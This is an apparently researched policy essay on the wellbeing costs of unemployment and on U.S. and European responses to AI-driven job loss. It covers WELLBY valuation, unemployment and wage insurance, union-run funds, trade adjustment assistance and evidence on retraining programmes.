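Lottery winners provide a different test because they can afford to stop working but aren't forced to. In studies from the United States and Sweden that Chan and colleagues review, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would not support most 40-year-olds for life. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to cut their hours.

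Winners were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or if their job was rewarding. The high percentages therefore show that many people want more from work than pay, but not that every job provides it. Someone with $5 million can also quit at any time, which may make the same job more pleasant.

Most retirees do well without work. In large American surveys, more than 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing changed little for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. It found no group in lasting decline, though it included only people who lived for roughly eight years or more after retiring.

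The exceptions are mostly people who did not choose to retire. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to, for example by a layoff, poor health or a relative who needed care. They report worse mental and physical health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Similarly, in one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worst, behind even those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. Poor health probably explains some of the difference among retirees, because illness pushes many people into retirement and statistical controls never capture it fully, but the pattern among mothers is harder to explain that way.

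Even a happy retirement has drawbacks. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement weakens people's memory and thinking. Retirement also slightly lowers people's sense of purpose on average, but those who leave physically hard jobs that gave them little control often gain purpose. Volunteering seems to help older people with both problems. Studies find benefits from as little as an hour a week, with few further gains above two hours. Some of the apparent benefit may be because healthier, happier people are more likely to volunteer.

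In Germany, the life satisfaction of unemployed people rises significantly when they reach pension age, although their income and daily routine hardly change. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could retire early, again without a significant rise in government payments. Extra money can therefore explain very little of the improvement. Chan and colleagues think it comes from a change in status, from someone who has failed to find work to a retiree who has earned a rest. Retirement also ends job applications and meetings with the benefits office, which could explain part of the relief.

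### The price of a year of unemployment

British officials have a method for putting a monetary value on some of this harm. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses a unit called the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The guidance values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. It also cites an estimate that being unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, not counting the effect of lost income.

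For a receptionist who is out of work for 18 months, the calculation is:

0.46 points × 1.5 years × £13,000 = £8,970

This is in addition to her lost wages. The low and high ends of both estimates imply that the figure could be from £5,700 to £12,720. The method is most useful for comparing programmes. Suppose that helping her look for work costs £1,000 and shortens her unemployment by three months. The gain in wellbeing is worth 0.46 × 0.25 × £13,000, or about £1,500, which is more than the help costs even before counting her extra earnings.

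The £13,000 is the midpoint between two estimates. The lower estimate starts from the value the government already places on a year of life in full health, about £70,000. The Treasury assumes that full health corresponds to a life satisfaction score of 8 and that a score of 1 is as bad as death, so it divides £70,000 by the seven points between them to get £10,000. The higher estimate comes from research on how much income affects life satisfaction.

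That research also allows a rough answer to the question of whether money is enough. It implies that when a person's income changes, life satisfaction changes by

1.96 × ln(new income ÷ old income)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the receptionist receives 45% of her former earnings, the International Labour Organization's minimum. Her lost income then costs her about 1.6 points of life satisfaction, more than three times the 0.46 points she loses from unemployment itself. On these numbers Fryer is right that money is the larger part of the problem. But replacing all of her earnings would still leave her 0.46 points down. To make that up with cash, the government would have to pay her 26% more than she used to earn, because 1.96 × ln(1.26) is about 0.46. No ordinary unemployment benefit is that generous, and one that was would give people a strong reason not to go back to work.

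The result depends heavily on the figure of 1.96. If income mattered half as much, the government would have to pay her 60% more than her old wage. On a benefit of 45% of that wage, the lost income would lower her score by 0.8 points, still more than unemployment itself would.

The £8,970 excludes changes in mood and purpose, which HM Treasury has no standard way to price. It also excludes harm that comes through illness, because the estimate of 0.46 points already allows for differences in health. Officials therefore have to count illness and early death separately. The calculation stops on the day she finds a job, so it misses any scarring and any drop in job quality. It relies entirely on life satisfaction, the one measure on which cash helped people in the refugee camp roughly as much as work did.

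The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* reports that the British government widely uses the WELLBY method of valuing wellbeing. The *Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for assessing spending proposals, kept the method in February and repeats that unemployment reduces people's happiness by more than their lower income would explain. In June an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the 2021 wellbeing guidance. She announced no update, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), so officials still have to adjust the method's 2019 price for inflation and growth themselves.

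### Choice, speed, purpose and norms

If choice matters as much as the studies of retirees and mothers suggest, the way an employer cuts jobs can affect wellbeing as much as the size of the severance payment. A medical practice that needs three receptionists instead of four could ask for a volunteer before picking someone. A 63-year-old might be glad to leave with a year's pay that would be little comfort to a 40-year-old colleague, and the practice would spend the same either way. It could also shorten all four receptionists' hours, and lottery winners' behaviour suggests that some workers would welcome this if they could afford it.

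Help also needs to arrive early. In Denmark the extra risk of death was highest in the year people lost their jobs, so a benefit or counselling appointment that takes six months to arrange comes after much of the danger has passed. *Health and mass unemployment events* reviews the damage from large layoffs and sets out a framework for preparing for them. It cites a British study in which workers who were still unemployed long after redundancy saw their doctors 57% more often than those who had found new jobs. Poor health makes it harder to find work, so unemployment did not cause all of that difference, but doctors near a closing call centre should expect more patients. A notice period lets officials contact workers before their last day.

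Cash can't directly give people a sense of purpose, though it can pay their bus fare to a volunteering shift. The refugees' job took about seven and a half hours a week, and the benefits of volunteering level off after an hour or two, so a substitute for work may not need to fill a working week, but it probably does need to be useful to somebody. Public employment schemes are one way to provide such work, but a pleasant two-month job in a refugee camp is weak evidence of what a large government programme would achieve.

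Social norms are harder for a government to change. Across 29 studies, unemployment harmed wellbeing more in countries where people felt more strongly that everyone ought to work. In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. A government could still avoid making the stigma worse. If clerical work has disappeared from a town, requiring a 62-year-old clerk to apply for ten clerical jobs a week reminds her of her failure without improving her chances. Letting her retire early might make her happier, but also worsen her memory and increase pension spending. Search requirements are easier to justify when jobs are plentiful, because they then help people return to work.

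How much of this would hold in an economy transformed by AI depends on how many people lose their jobs. If AI causes a lasting decline in some occupations while unemployment stays around 4%, most of a displaced clerk's friends and neighbours will still be working. Her position will be much like that of the unemployed people in these studies, so their experience is a good guide to hers.

Losing a job would be different in a general shortage of paid work, because being unemployed would no longer be unusual. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, the rest of their household or many others in their region are also out of work. Chan and colleagues think the stigma could fade if most people no longer had jobs. But in Denmark, the effect of job loss on mortality was larger where local unemployment was high. People who still have jobs can also become less happy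 when unemployment rises around them, perhaps because they fear losing their own.

Marienthal and the refugee camps also give reason for caution, because they suggest that lacking work can harm people even where hardly anyone has a job. Nobody in either place stood out for being jobless, but the villagers still lost interest in things they used to enjoy, and the refugees still benefited from a simple part-time job. Both groups were very poor, however, and people in a country made rich by AI would not have to be.

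Retired people are the closest thing to a large, reasonably comfortable group living without work, and most of them are satisfied with their lives. But they have pensions they expect to keep, whereas people who depend on a new government payment might worry about losing it. Most retired people also chose when to stop working, after a career that others think earned them a rest. A 23-year-old who never gets a first job would have made no such choice and would have no career behind her. None of these studies shows how she would fare over the next forty years on a generous income.

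## Insurance against lost earnings

According to the Treasury's figures, an unemployed receptionist's life satisfaction suffers more from lost income than from unemployment itself, so replacing some of her pay would undo much of the damage. Unemployment insurance does this while she has no job, and wage insurance does it after she takes a job that pays less than her last one. The United States has had unemployment insurance since 1935, but it has offered wage insurance only to a small group of older workers, and Congress let that program lapse in 2022.

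### From dismissal to payment

When an American receptionist claims unemployment insurance, her state checks why she lost her job, whether she is looking for another, and whether she earned enough as an employee during a "base period", usually about a year. If she qualifies, she receives a share of her old wage (the replacement rate) each week, up to a maximum. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks.

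Employers finance the benefits through a payroll tax, which is one reason the system leaves out the self-employed and most gig workers. There were about 16.5 million of these workers in 2025, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, a column from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. The system also leaves out almost everyone looking for a first job.

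The benefit is modest even for people who qualify. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses an average benefit of $5,031 a quarter. That would replace 42% of the roughly $11,900 a quarter that workers in the study had earned before losing their jobs.

The weekly maximum makes the replacement rate much lower for well-paid office workers. Take an invented state that replaces half of former pay up to $500 a week, and where the average wage is $1,400 a week. The table compares its benefits with the minimum standards in a draft bill that Senator Ron Wyden released on 23 October 2026:

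| Former salary | Weekly pay | Benefit in the invented state | Benefit under the draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $769 | $385 (50%) | $577 (75%) |
| $80,000 | $1,538 | $500 (33%) | $933 (61%) |
| $150,000 | $2,885 | $500 (17%) | $933 (32%) |

In this state, a software developer earning $80,000 a year who was out of work for 26 weeks would lose $40,000 in pay and receive $13,000 in benefits. The tax that funds the benefits is also capped. The federal part applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, and some states set their own limit not much higher. Those states collect roughly as much tax for a receptionist as for a developer, so they could not easily pay the developer three times as much in benefits.

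U.S. Senator Wyden's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and to replace 75% of wages in the worker's best recent quarter. States could cap the benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state that set the lowest permitted cap, anyone who had earned more than about 89% of the average wage (two-thirds divided by 75%) would reach it. In the example, that is a salary of about $64,700, compared with $52,000 before.

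A cap on benefits makes some sense, because well-paid workers usually have more savings and a high earner's full benefit would cost as much as several receptionists'. But many of the occupations most exposed to AI are well paid, and a developer with a mortgage can use up her savings quickly. The bill's higher cap would help her most if she could expect to find similar work within a few months, and would help less if her new job paid permanently lower wages.

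### Half of the pay cut, with two ceilings

Suppose the receptionist used to earn $40,000 and finds a new job that pays $32,000. Her unemployment benefit stops on the day she starts, although she is still $8,000 a year worse off.

America's wage insurance scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It began as a pilot in 2002 and became permanent in 2009. Workers aged 50 or older received up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. They could receive at most $10,000 in total, and only if their new job paid $50,000 a year or less. From 2009 to 2011 these limits were $12,000 and $55,000.

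Half the gap for two years equals one full year's gap, so the $10,000 ceiling reduced the payment whenever a worker's annual pay fell by more than $10,000. The table assumes that each worker found the new job soon enough to use the full two years:

| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap over two years | Paid under the usual limits | Paid under the 2009–11 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
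| $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| $80,000 | $55,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

A developer whose salary fell from $80,000 to $55,000 would have received nothing under the usual rules, because her new salary was too high. Under the 2009–11 limits, she would have barely qualified. She would have received payments at a rate of $12,500 a year, reaching the $12,000 ceiling after about eleven and a half months.

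The salary limit also gave some workers a reason to take a lower-paid job. Over two years, a job at $50,000 plus $10,000 of wage insurance brought in $110,000 before tax, the same as a job at $55,000 without it. A job at $52,000 brought in only $104,000, so a developer offered both $50,000 and $52,000 would have been better off taking the lower salary, at least until the insurance ended. A scheme could avoid this by reducing the payment gradually as the new salary rises.

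These limits mattered less to the people who used the scheme. About 85% of recipients never reached the maximum, and the average recipient claimed about $5,600. Recipients came mostly from firms hit by imports, where few people earned as much as a developer. If AI displaces better-paid workers, the same limits would exclude many more of them.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Wage insurance could either help or harm a worker's career. It makes a lower-paid job worth taking, so people may return to work sooner, before they have a long gap on their CVs. But they might also take poor jobs and be stuck in them when the subsidy ends.

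Hyman and colleagues tested this with American payroll records on 76,500 workers who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. Colleagues laid off just before and just after turning 50 are very similar, but only the older ones could claim wage insurance immediately. A jump in employment at age 50 would therefore suggest that the insurance worked.

The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To allow for this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been refused. Two years after the layoffs, employment among these workers was 7.7 percentage points lower just above age 50 than just below it. At approved firms, it was 8.8 points higher just above 50. The difference, about 16 points, is the estimated effect of being eligible for wage insurance.

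Eligibility raised employment by between 8 and 17 percentage points over the first two years after the job loss. The effect disappeared after four years, by which time ineligible workers had found work too. Over those four years, similar ineligible workers earned $68,630 in total, and eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Eligible workers also found their first new job about three months sooner. The study found no sign that they settled for lower wages or less stable jobs, but they were no more likely to move into a different industry.

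The scheme also appears to have saved the government money. The government spent an average of about $2,970 per eligible worker on payments, including workers who did not claim, and $149 on administration. It gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from higher income tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits.

Slightly more than half of that gain came from paying out less in unemployment benefits, which workers in the trade programme could draw for much longer than 26 weeks while they trained. Ordinary claimants would often have run out of benefits anyway, so getting them back to work faster would save less. But the extra tax alone, roughly $5,000 per worker, would have covered the cost.

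The estimate of 16 points holds only if disability rules affected the refused and approved workers similarly. If they didn't, the effect might be closer to 9 points, the jump at the approved firms alone. Hyman and colleagues find that the scheme pays for itself even at 9 points. They focused on firms where they expected many workers to claim, because only about half of eligible workers had heard of the scheme. The results were similar when they included the other firms.

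Other studies are less encouraging. Canada tried a 75% subsidy that required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few applied. The weak results in both countries may reflect obstacles to claiming. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the American scheme in one state, also found that the scheme raised employment in the short run, but its long-run results looked similar to those of the programme's training.

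### From 30,000 workers to millions

Economists have proposed broader wage insurance since the 1980s. Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, is one of its most persistent supporters. In a Brookings release (2016), he recommended it as a potentially bipartisan way to help laid-off workers and keep them in the labour force. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, he now proposes a costed scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

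The cost of a scheme depends mainly on how many people claim and how high the ceiling on payments is. If a million displaced workers a year each received the $5,600 that recipients averaged under the trade scheme, payments would total $5.6 billion for each year's group. If each had gone from $80,000 to $55,000 and there were no ceiling, the total would be $25 billion. The evidence that wage insurance pays for itself comes from the smaller payments, and nobody has tested whether payments four times as large would get people back to work faster.

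Expanding the trade scheme could also weaken its effects. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants they were. If everyone were eligible, employers might offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Eligible workers might also have taken some of their jobs from other applicants. This matters little in a small scheme, but if every applicant had the same subsidy, it would give none of them an advantage over the others.

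The results also come from people around age 50, who have less time to benefit from a new career than 30-year-olds do. Wage insurance might make a younger worker more willing to take an entry-level job in a growing industry, or it might lead her to take a dead-end job too soon. A government could find out by extending the insurance to younger workers in a few states first.

Two years of payments is too short for people whose pay never recovers. A receptionist who earns $8,000 less a year for ten years loses $80,000 but would receive only $8,000 from the insurance. Wage insurance makes the first lower-paid job easier to accept, but it falls far short of the full compensation that the argument for relying on protection alone requires.

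### Do benefits keep people out of work?

Insurance can change how people behave, which economists call moral hazard. Someone receiving unemployment benefits may search less hard or turn down a job she would otherwise have taken. With this risk in mind, the Trump administration has proposed a rule that would make claimants look for more jobs each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*.

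The incentive to stay on benefits is strongest for people who face a permanent pay cut. Suppose the receptionist who used to earn $40,000 is offered a job at $32,000. A 50% benefit pays her at a rate of $20,000 a year, so working brings in $12,000 more. A 75% benefit pays $30,000, so working full time brings in only $2,000 more, before tax and travel costs. Wage insurance that covers half the gap between her old and new pay would raise that to $6,000. A government that adopts a replacement rate as high as Wyden's therefore has a good reason to add wage insurance.

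Benefits lengthen unemployment, but people who take longer to find work are not necessarily avoiding it. In *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008), the economist Raj Chetty estimated that about 60% of the extra time Americans spend out of work when benefits rise comes from having cash to live on while they look. The rest comes from benefits reducing the financial gain from taking a job. A receptionist with $200 in the bank may have to take the first job she finds unless a benefit lets her hold out for a better one.

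Paying benefits for longer still costs governments money. Hyman and colleagues cite estimates that each dollar of net government spending on unemployment insurance is worth between 40 cents and a dollar to recipients. These estimates give no extra weight to recipients being poorer than the average taxpayer, so the insurance can still be worthwhile when the figure is below a dollar.

Moral hazard should matter less when there are few jobs. If 20 people want one receptionist's job and one of them decides to stay on benefits instead, someone else takes it and total employment hardly changes. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender studied two decades of German benefit rules in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (2012). They found that an extra month of benefits lengthened time out of work by about the same amount in recessions as in good times,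 or somewhat less. But many more people used up their benefits in recessions, so the extra month reached more people who needed it.

This is a reason to pay the benefit for longer when unemployment is high. The proposed search rule is easier to defend at November's unemployment rate than it would be in a slump.

### Letting unions run the fund

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes "worker choice" insurance funds run by unions or other worker organisations that the government has certified. A receptionist could choose such a fund instead of her state's scheme. Her payroll contributions would go to the fund, which would pay her benefits and help her find work or retrain. Employers, workers and the federal government would all help finance the funds, which could charge extra for additional services.

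Unions already run unemployment funds in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden. A union knows which local employers are hiring and which treat people badly, while a state benefits office may not. Hertel-Fernandez also wants the funds to put people in contact with unions, whose share of the American workforce has fallen from about a third in the 1950s to one in ten. Stronger unions could bargain over how employers use AI. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

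If workers can choose between union funds and the state, people in threatened occupations might join the union funds while people in safe ones stay with the state. The union funds would then pay out more and need higher contributions or larger subsidies. Hertel-Fernandez proposes that states transfer enough money to cover the benefits, which would solve this problem as long as states made the transfers. Employers and Republicans would probably also object to using a public programme to recruit union members.

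If a union fund paid the same benefits under the same rules, the developer's benefits would still be capped and the graduate would still get nothing. Hertel-Fernandez accepts this and wants the funds he proposes to come with wider reforms to benefits and access.

### When workers had to prove the cause

When help depends on why someone lost a job, it can fail to reach workers, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did at first. Congress created the program in 1962 for workers who could show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The first approvals came in November 1969.

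Congress loosened the test in 1974 and told officials to decide within 60 days. Officials approved help for 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. But the Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied afterwards, perhaps because many thought the programme no longer existed.

Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed a lot of discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. The Department of Labor assigned cases to investigators at random, and Hyman and colleagues report that this assignment played an important part in who got approved. Workers with similar cases could therefore get different decisions depending on the investigator.

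AI would make this harder. Customs records imports, and a single petition can cover hundreds of workers when a factory closes, but investigating one receptionist's dismissal might cost more than several weeks of her benefit.

In 2021 the programme spent $441 million on only 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each. Congress might never have approved that much for everyone who loses a job. But even a large benefit is poor insurance if most displaced workers never receive it, because workers cannot count on it.

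Most of Wyden's bill would cover people whatever the cause of their job loss, an approach the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends. The exception is a new benefit, Transition Wages, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes as help during retraining for workers displaced by AI disruption. It would provide up to 26 extra weeks of support, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). To run it, officials would need a workable definition of AI disruption. They could avoid having to define it by opening the benefit to anyone from an occupation in long-term decline, whatever the cause.

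A separate jobseeker's allowance would go to people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers. Equitable Growth's column describes such an allowance as a modest weekly payment that could also cover people entering the labour market. It would be the first benefit in this section to reach a graduate who has never had a job. The bill would also count earnings from a worker's most recently completed quarter, as many states already do in some cases. A receptionist who started in January and lost her job in early October would then have three quarters of pay on her record instead of two.

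### Help that starts by itself

Benefits need to arrive before people have spent their savings. Congress can act quickly in a sudden crisis. In March 2020, it extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States. According to Equitable Growth's column, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%, though it was 90% in California and only 25% in Florida. A slow decline in clerical work would not create the same urgency, and Congress let trade assistance lapse in 2022.

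An automatic trigger can extend unemployment benefits without a new vote. The United States already has one in Extended Benefits, which adds 13 weeks, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment passes a set level. Wyden's bill would have the federal government pay the whole cost, revise the triggers and lengthen the benefits. Blake reports that people could receive benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%.

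The American labour force is about 170 million people, so the number unemployed would have to rise by more than 7 million from November for the national rate to reach that level. If all 6.1 million highly exposed workers with little capacity to adapt lost their jobs, and none of them found another or stopped looking, the national rate would rise from 4.0% to about 7.6%, still too low to start the 52 weeks. Some states would pass 8.5% because clerical work is more common there, but a receptionist in another state could face equally poor prospects and get less help.

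This trigger therefore suits a short, general rise in unemployment better than a lasting decline in some occupations. To respond to a lasting decline, a government could instead track how long people from each occupation take to find work, or the share who exhaust their benefits. If former receptionists were taking twice as long as usual to find jobs, their benefits could last longer even while the national unemployment rate stayed at 4%. The government would not have to establish whether AI was responsible, but it would need good data on small groups, and a few bad months could trigger the extension by accident.

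Governments still have to set up a trigger before the losses happen. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about AI's pace does not justify delay. Wyden's bill was still a draft in early December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances, but it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even if it passed, states could wait until January 2028 to adopt its main minimum standards.

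No trigger can make unemployment insurance work well if there is a general shortage of paid work. A year of benefits would run out for millions of people at about the same time. AI Frontiers warns that there would also be less payroll to tax, because fewer people would be working. Wage insurance would pay most displaced workers nothing, because they would have no new wages to top up. Monroe (2026) concludes in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies.

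## Retraining and help into new work

Insurance can support a displaced receptionist while she looks for work, and top up her wages if her next job pays less, but it doesn't qualify her for a better job. Retraining might, and many of the recent bills in Congress would pay for it. But retraining can mean anything from a two-week course to a four-year degree, and evidence that one kind works is little reason to think the others do.

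### Five kinds of help

| Kind of help | What the person gets | What it assumes about demand for labour |
|---|---|---|
| Job-search help | Advice, introductions to employers, a better CV | Employers already want the skills she has |
| Short course | Weeks or months of teaching, often for a licence or certificate | A nearby occupation has vacancies now |
| Sector programme | A course designed with local employers, plus help getting hired | An industry will keep hiring locally for several years |
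| Apprenticeship | A paid job with training | One employer needs her now, and others will value the skill later |
| Long formal study | A degree or diploma | An occupation will pay well for decades |

Longer training can prepare someone for a more different job, but it requires predicting further ahead what employers will want. A better CV helps the receptionist if other medical practices are hiring. If they have all bought the same booking software, it only gives her an advantage over other receptionists competing for fewer jobs. A nursing degree would let her leave that competition, but it would help her only if hospitals still need nurses in 2045.

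Apprenticeships and sector programmes do not depend on past insurance contributions, so they can also help a graduate who has never had a job.

### What the main American programme does

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 law, pays for most federal help with training and job search. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million completed periods of participation from 2017 to 2023. Only about 4.5% included formal training. In the rest, people mostly got careers advice and help finding vacancies.

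Jacobs and Canedy measured an occupation's exposure to automation by how much of it is routine, meaning repetitive mental or manual tasks. Half of a person's score on their index is the change in pay, and the other half is the change in routine work. Any score above zero counts as an improvement, so a pay rise alone can be enough.

By that standard, 61% of trainees were better off afterwards, but so were 58% of people who got no training. Among participants with usable records, 27% stayed in the same occupation and 45% in the same industry. Trainees were more likely to move into work with fewer routine mental tasks (39%, compared with about 22% of other participants). But some trainees moved the opposite way, and the average trainee's work became only slightly less routine. Apprentices did better than most, with 71% improving. Their pay rose, but on average their new work was just as routine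 as their old work.

Some of these findings are simple counts, such as the share of people who got training. The comparisons between groups are weaker, because they do not show what the training caused:

- People choose to train, and those who do may be more determined.
- Trainees had earned only about half as much as other participants beforehand, often after a temporary dip, so their pay might have risen anyway.
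- The index leaves out people with no earnings afterwards, who probably include the programme's worst failures.
- Only about 1% of the records contain enough information on occupations to calculate the main index. Jacobs and Canedy reweighted these records to resemble the whole, but offices that keep good records may also run better programmes.

Whether a job is routine is also a poor guide to how exposed it is to AI. A cashier who becomes a junior programmer does less routine work but is more exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used a measure of AI exposure instead, and compared WIOA trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter than the comparison group before 2020, and about $3,000 more by 2022–24. Most of that gain came from moving into less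 exposed occupations.

Both studies could be right. Most of Jacobs and Canedy's participants never trained, so a programme can rarely move people to safer work even if the training it does provide is good. But gains of $3,000 a quarter may be hard to repeat. An earlier abstract of the second study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), attributes the positive returns to the years when labour shortages were worst. It also reports that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

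### Courses built around vacancies

Sector programmes have the best evidence because researchers have allocated places at random. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four American trials with 6,465 participants. A typical provider screens applicants and works with local employers to find well-paid jobs that are in demand. It then teaches job-specific and general workplace skills, helps people finish the course, finds them work and keeps in touch afterwards.

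| Trial | Jobs people trained for | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Computer repair, medical office work, construction, manufacturing | 29% | No later figure |
| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport | 14% | About 12%, after six years |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34%, in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Nursing and other health care | None, as many were still studying | Between 12% and 34%, after 11 years |

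The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants employed in the industries it targeted. However, one of its four providers had little effect on earnings.

Suppose a receptionist whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 gained the same 12% as people in WorkAdvance. She would earn $3,840 more a year, almost half of what she lost. But the trials mostly served people on low incomes without degrees, and providers accepted only applicants who met requirements such as a minimum level of reading and maths. The trials therefore show that the programmes worked for people who passed the screening, but not whether they would help those who didn't.

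The research organisation MDRC put the cost of WorkAdvance at $5,200 to $6,700 per person in its 2016 evaluation, *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy*. Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, but employers paid more than half in return for interns. Training vouchers under WIOA cost about $500 million a year for some 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Recipients have to choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on results.

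### Gramm and Solon's case against retraining

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubt that any of this spending is worthwhile. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), they argue that Americans prosper partly because workers move quickly from declining firms to growing ones, and that government help slows them down. Their main evidence is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined training with longer unemployment benefits. They write that it did not raise participants' earnings, that people used it mostly as income support, and that similar workers outside the programme found jobs faster. They add that each extra week of unemployment benefit keeps a person out of work for up to one more day.

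Several official evaluations support them. The best known, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and pay, but they had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* notes that three earlier evaluations had also found the programme ineffective, and concludes that Congress should let it expire.

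However, four years may be too short a test. People who take a course return to work later than people who skip it, and many of Mathematica's trainees finished during the worst recession in decades. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 displaced workers for longer. He compared similar workers whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Workers who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, they were also much more likely to change industry or move to another local labour market.

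So Gramm and Solon go too far when they say the programme did not improve earnings, but the gains were expensive. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extra unemployment benefits $15,000 a year, for a total of up to $50,000 per person over two years. Hyman estimates the annual return on this spending at between 0% and 9.1%. He considers that a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the programme. The advantage also faded, and by the tenth year the two groups had the same annual income. This fading occurred only in states with short training, and Hyman suspects that the skills taught there had gone out of date.

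The programme also reached too few people. Jacob Leibenluft, a former Biden administration official, writes for Equitable Growth that fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training between 2004 and 2006, although Chinese competition may have eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. He blames slow decisions, unreliable funding and poor design. Workers often waited months or years after a layoff for help. In the 1980s, states had to reapply for administrative money every year, so they couldn't hire permanent staff to advise people. Leibenluft proposes a deadline for approving help, automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations, and sector programmes that pay people enough to live on while they train.

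He also describes an automation fund that the meatpacking company Armour and its unions set up in the 1960s and ran jointly with outside experts. Its first efforts went badly, but the managers adjusted the mix of retraining and help with moving house as they learned what worked. Trade assistance, by contrast, could hardly change without an act of Congress.

*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that retraining budgets are too small to offset much of what displaced workers lose. If money spent on training earned a generous 10% a year, a $2,500 voucher would raise the receptionist's pay by $250 a year. Restoring the $8,000 a year she lost would take $80,000 of training. WorkAdvance seems to have done much better than 10%, which is a good reason to expand programmes like it, but nobody has shown that they would do as well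 with a million less carefully chosen trainees.

### A degree after an injury

The most impressive returns come from Denmark, where the training studied was far longer than most governments offer displaced workers. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) studied people who could no longer do physical jobs after an accident at work. Danish rules allow a carpenter to start a degree in construction architecture immediately, while a landscape gardener with similar schooling must first finish high school. Humlum and colleagues compared injured workers who could start a degree directly with similar workers who could not.

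About 80% of those who retrained because they had access found work, and those who did earned 25% more than before the accident. Averaged over the whole group, earnings were about the same as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Without the degree, the same people would have ended up entirely on disability benefits. Retraining produced a surplus of about half a million dollars per person, or 680% of its cost, which implies a cost of around $75,000. The government recovered its spending four times over through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

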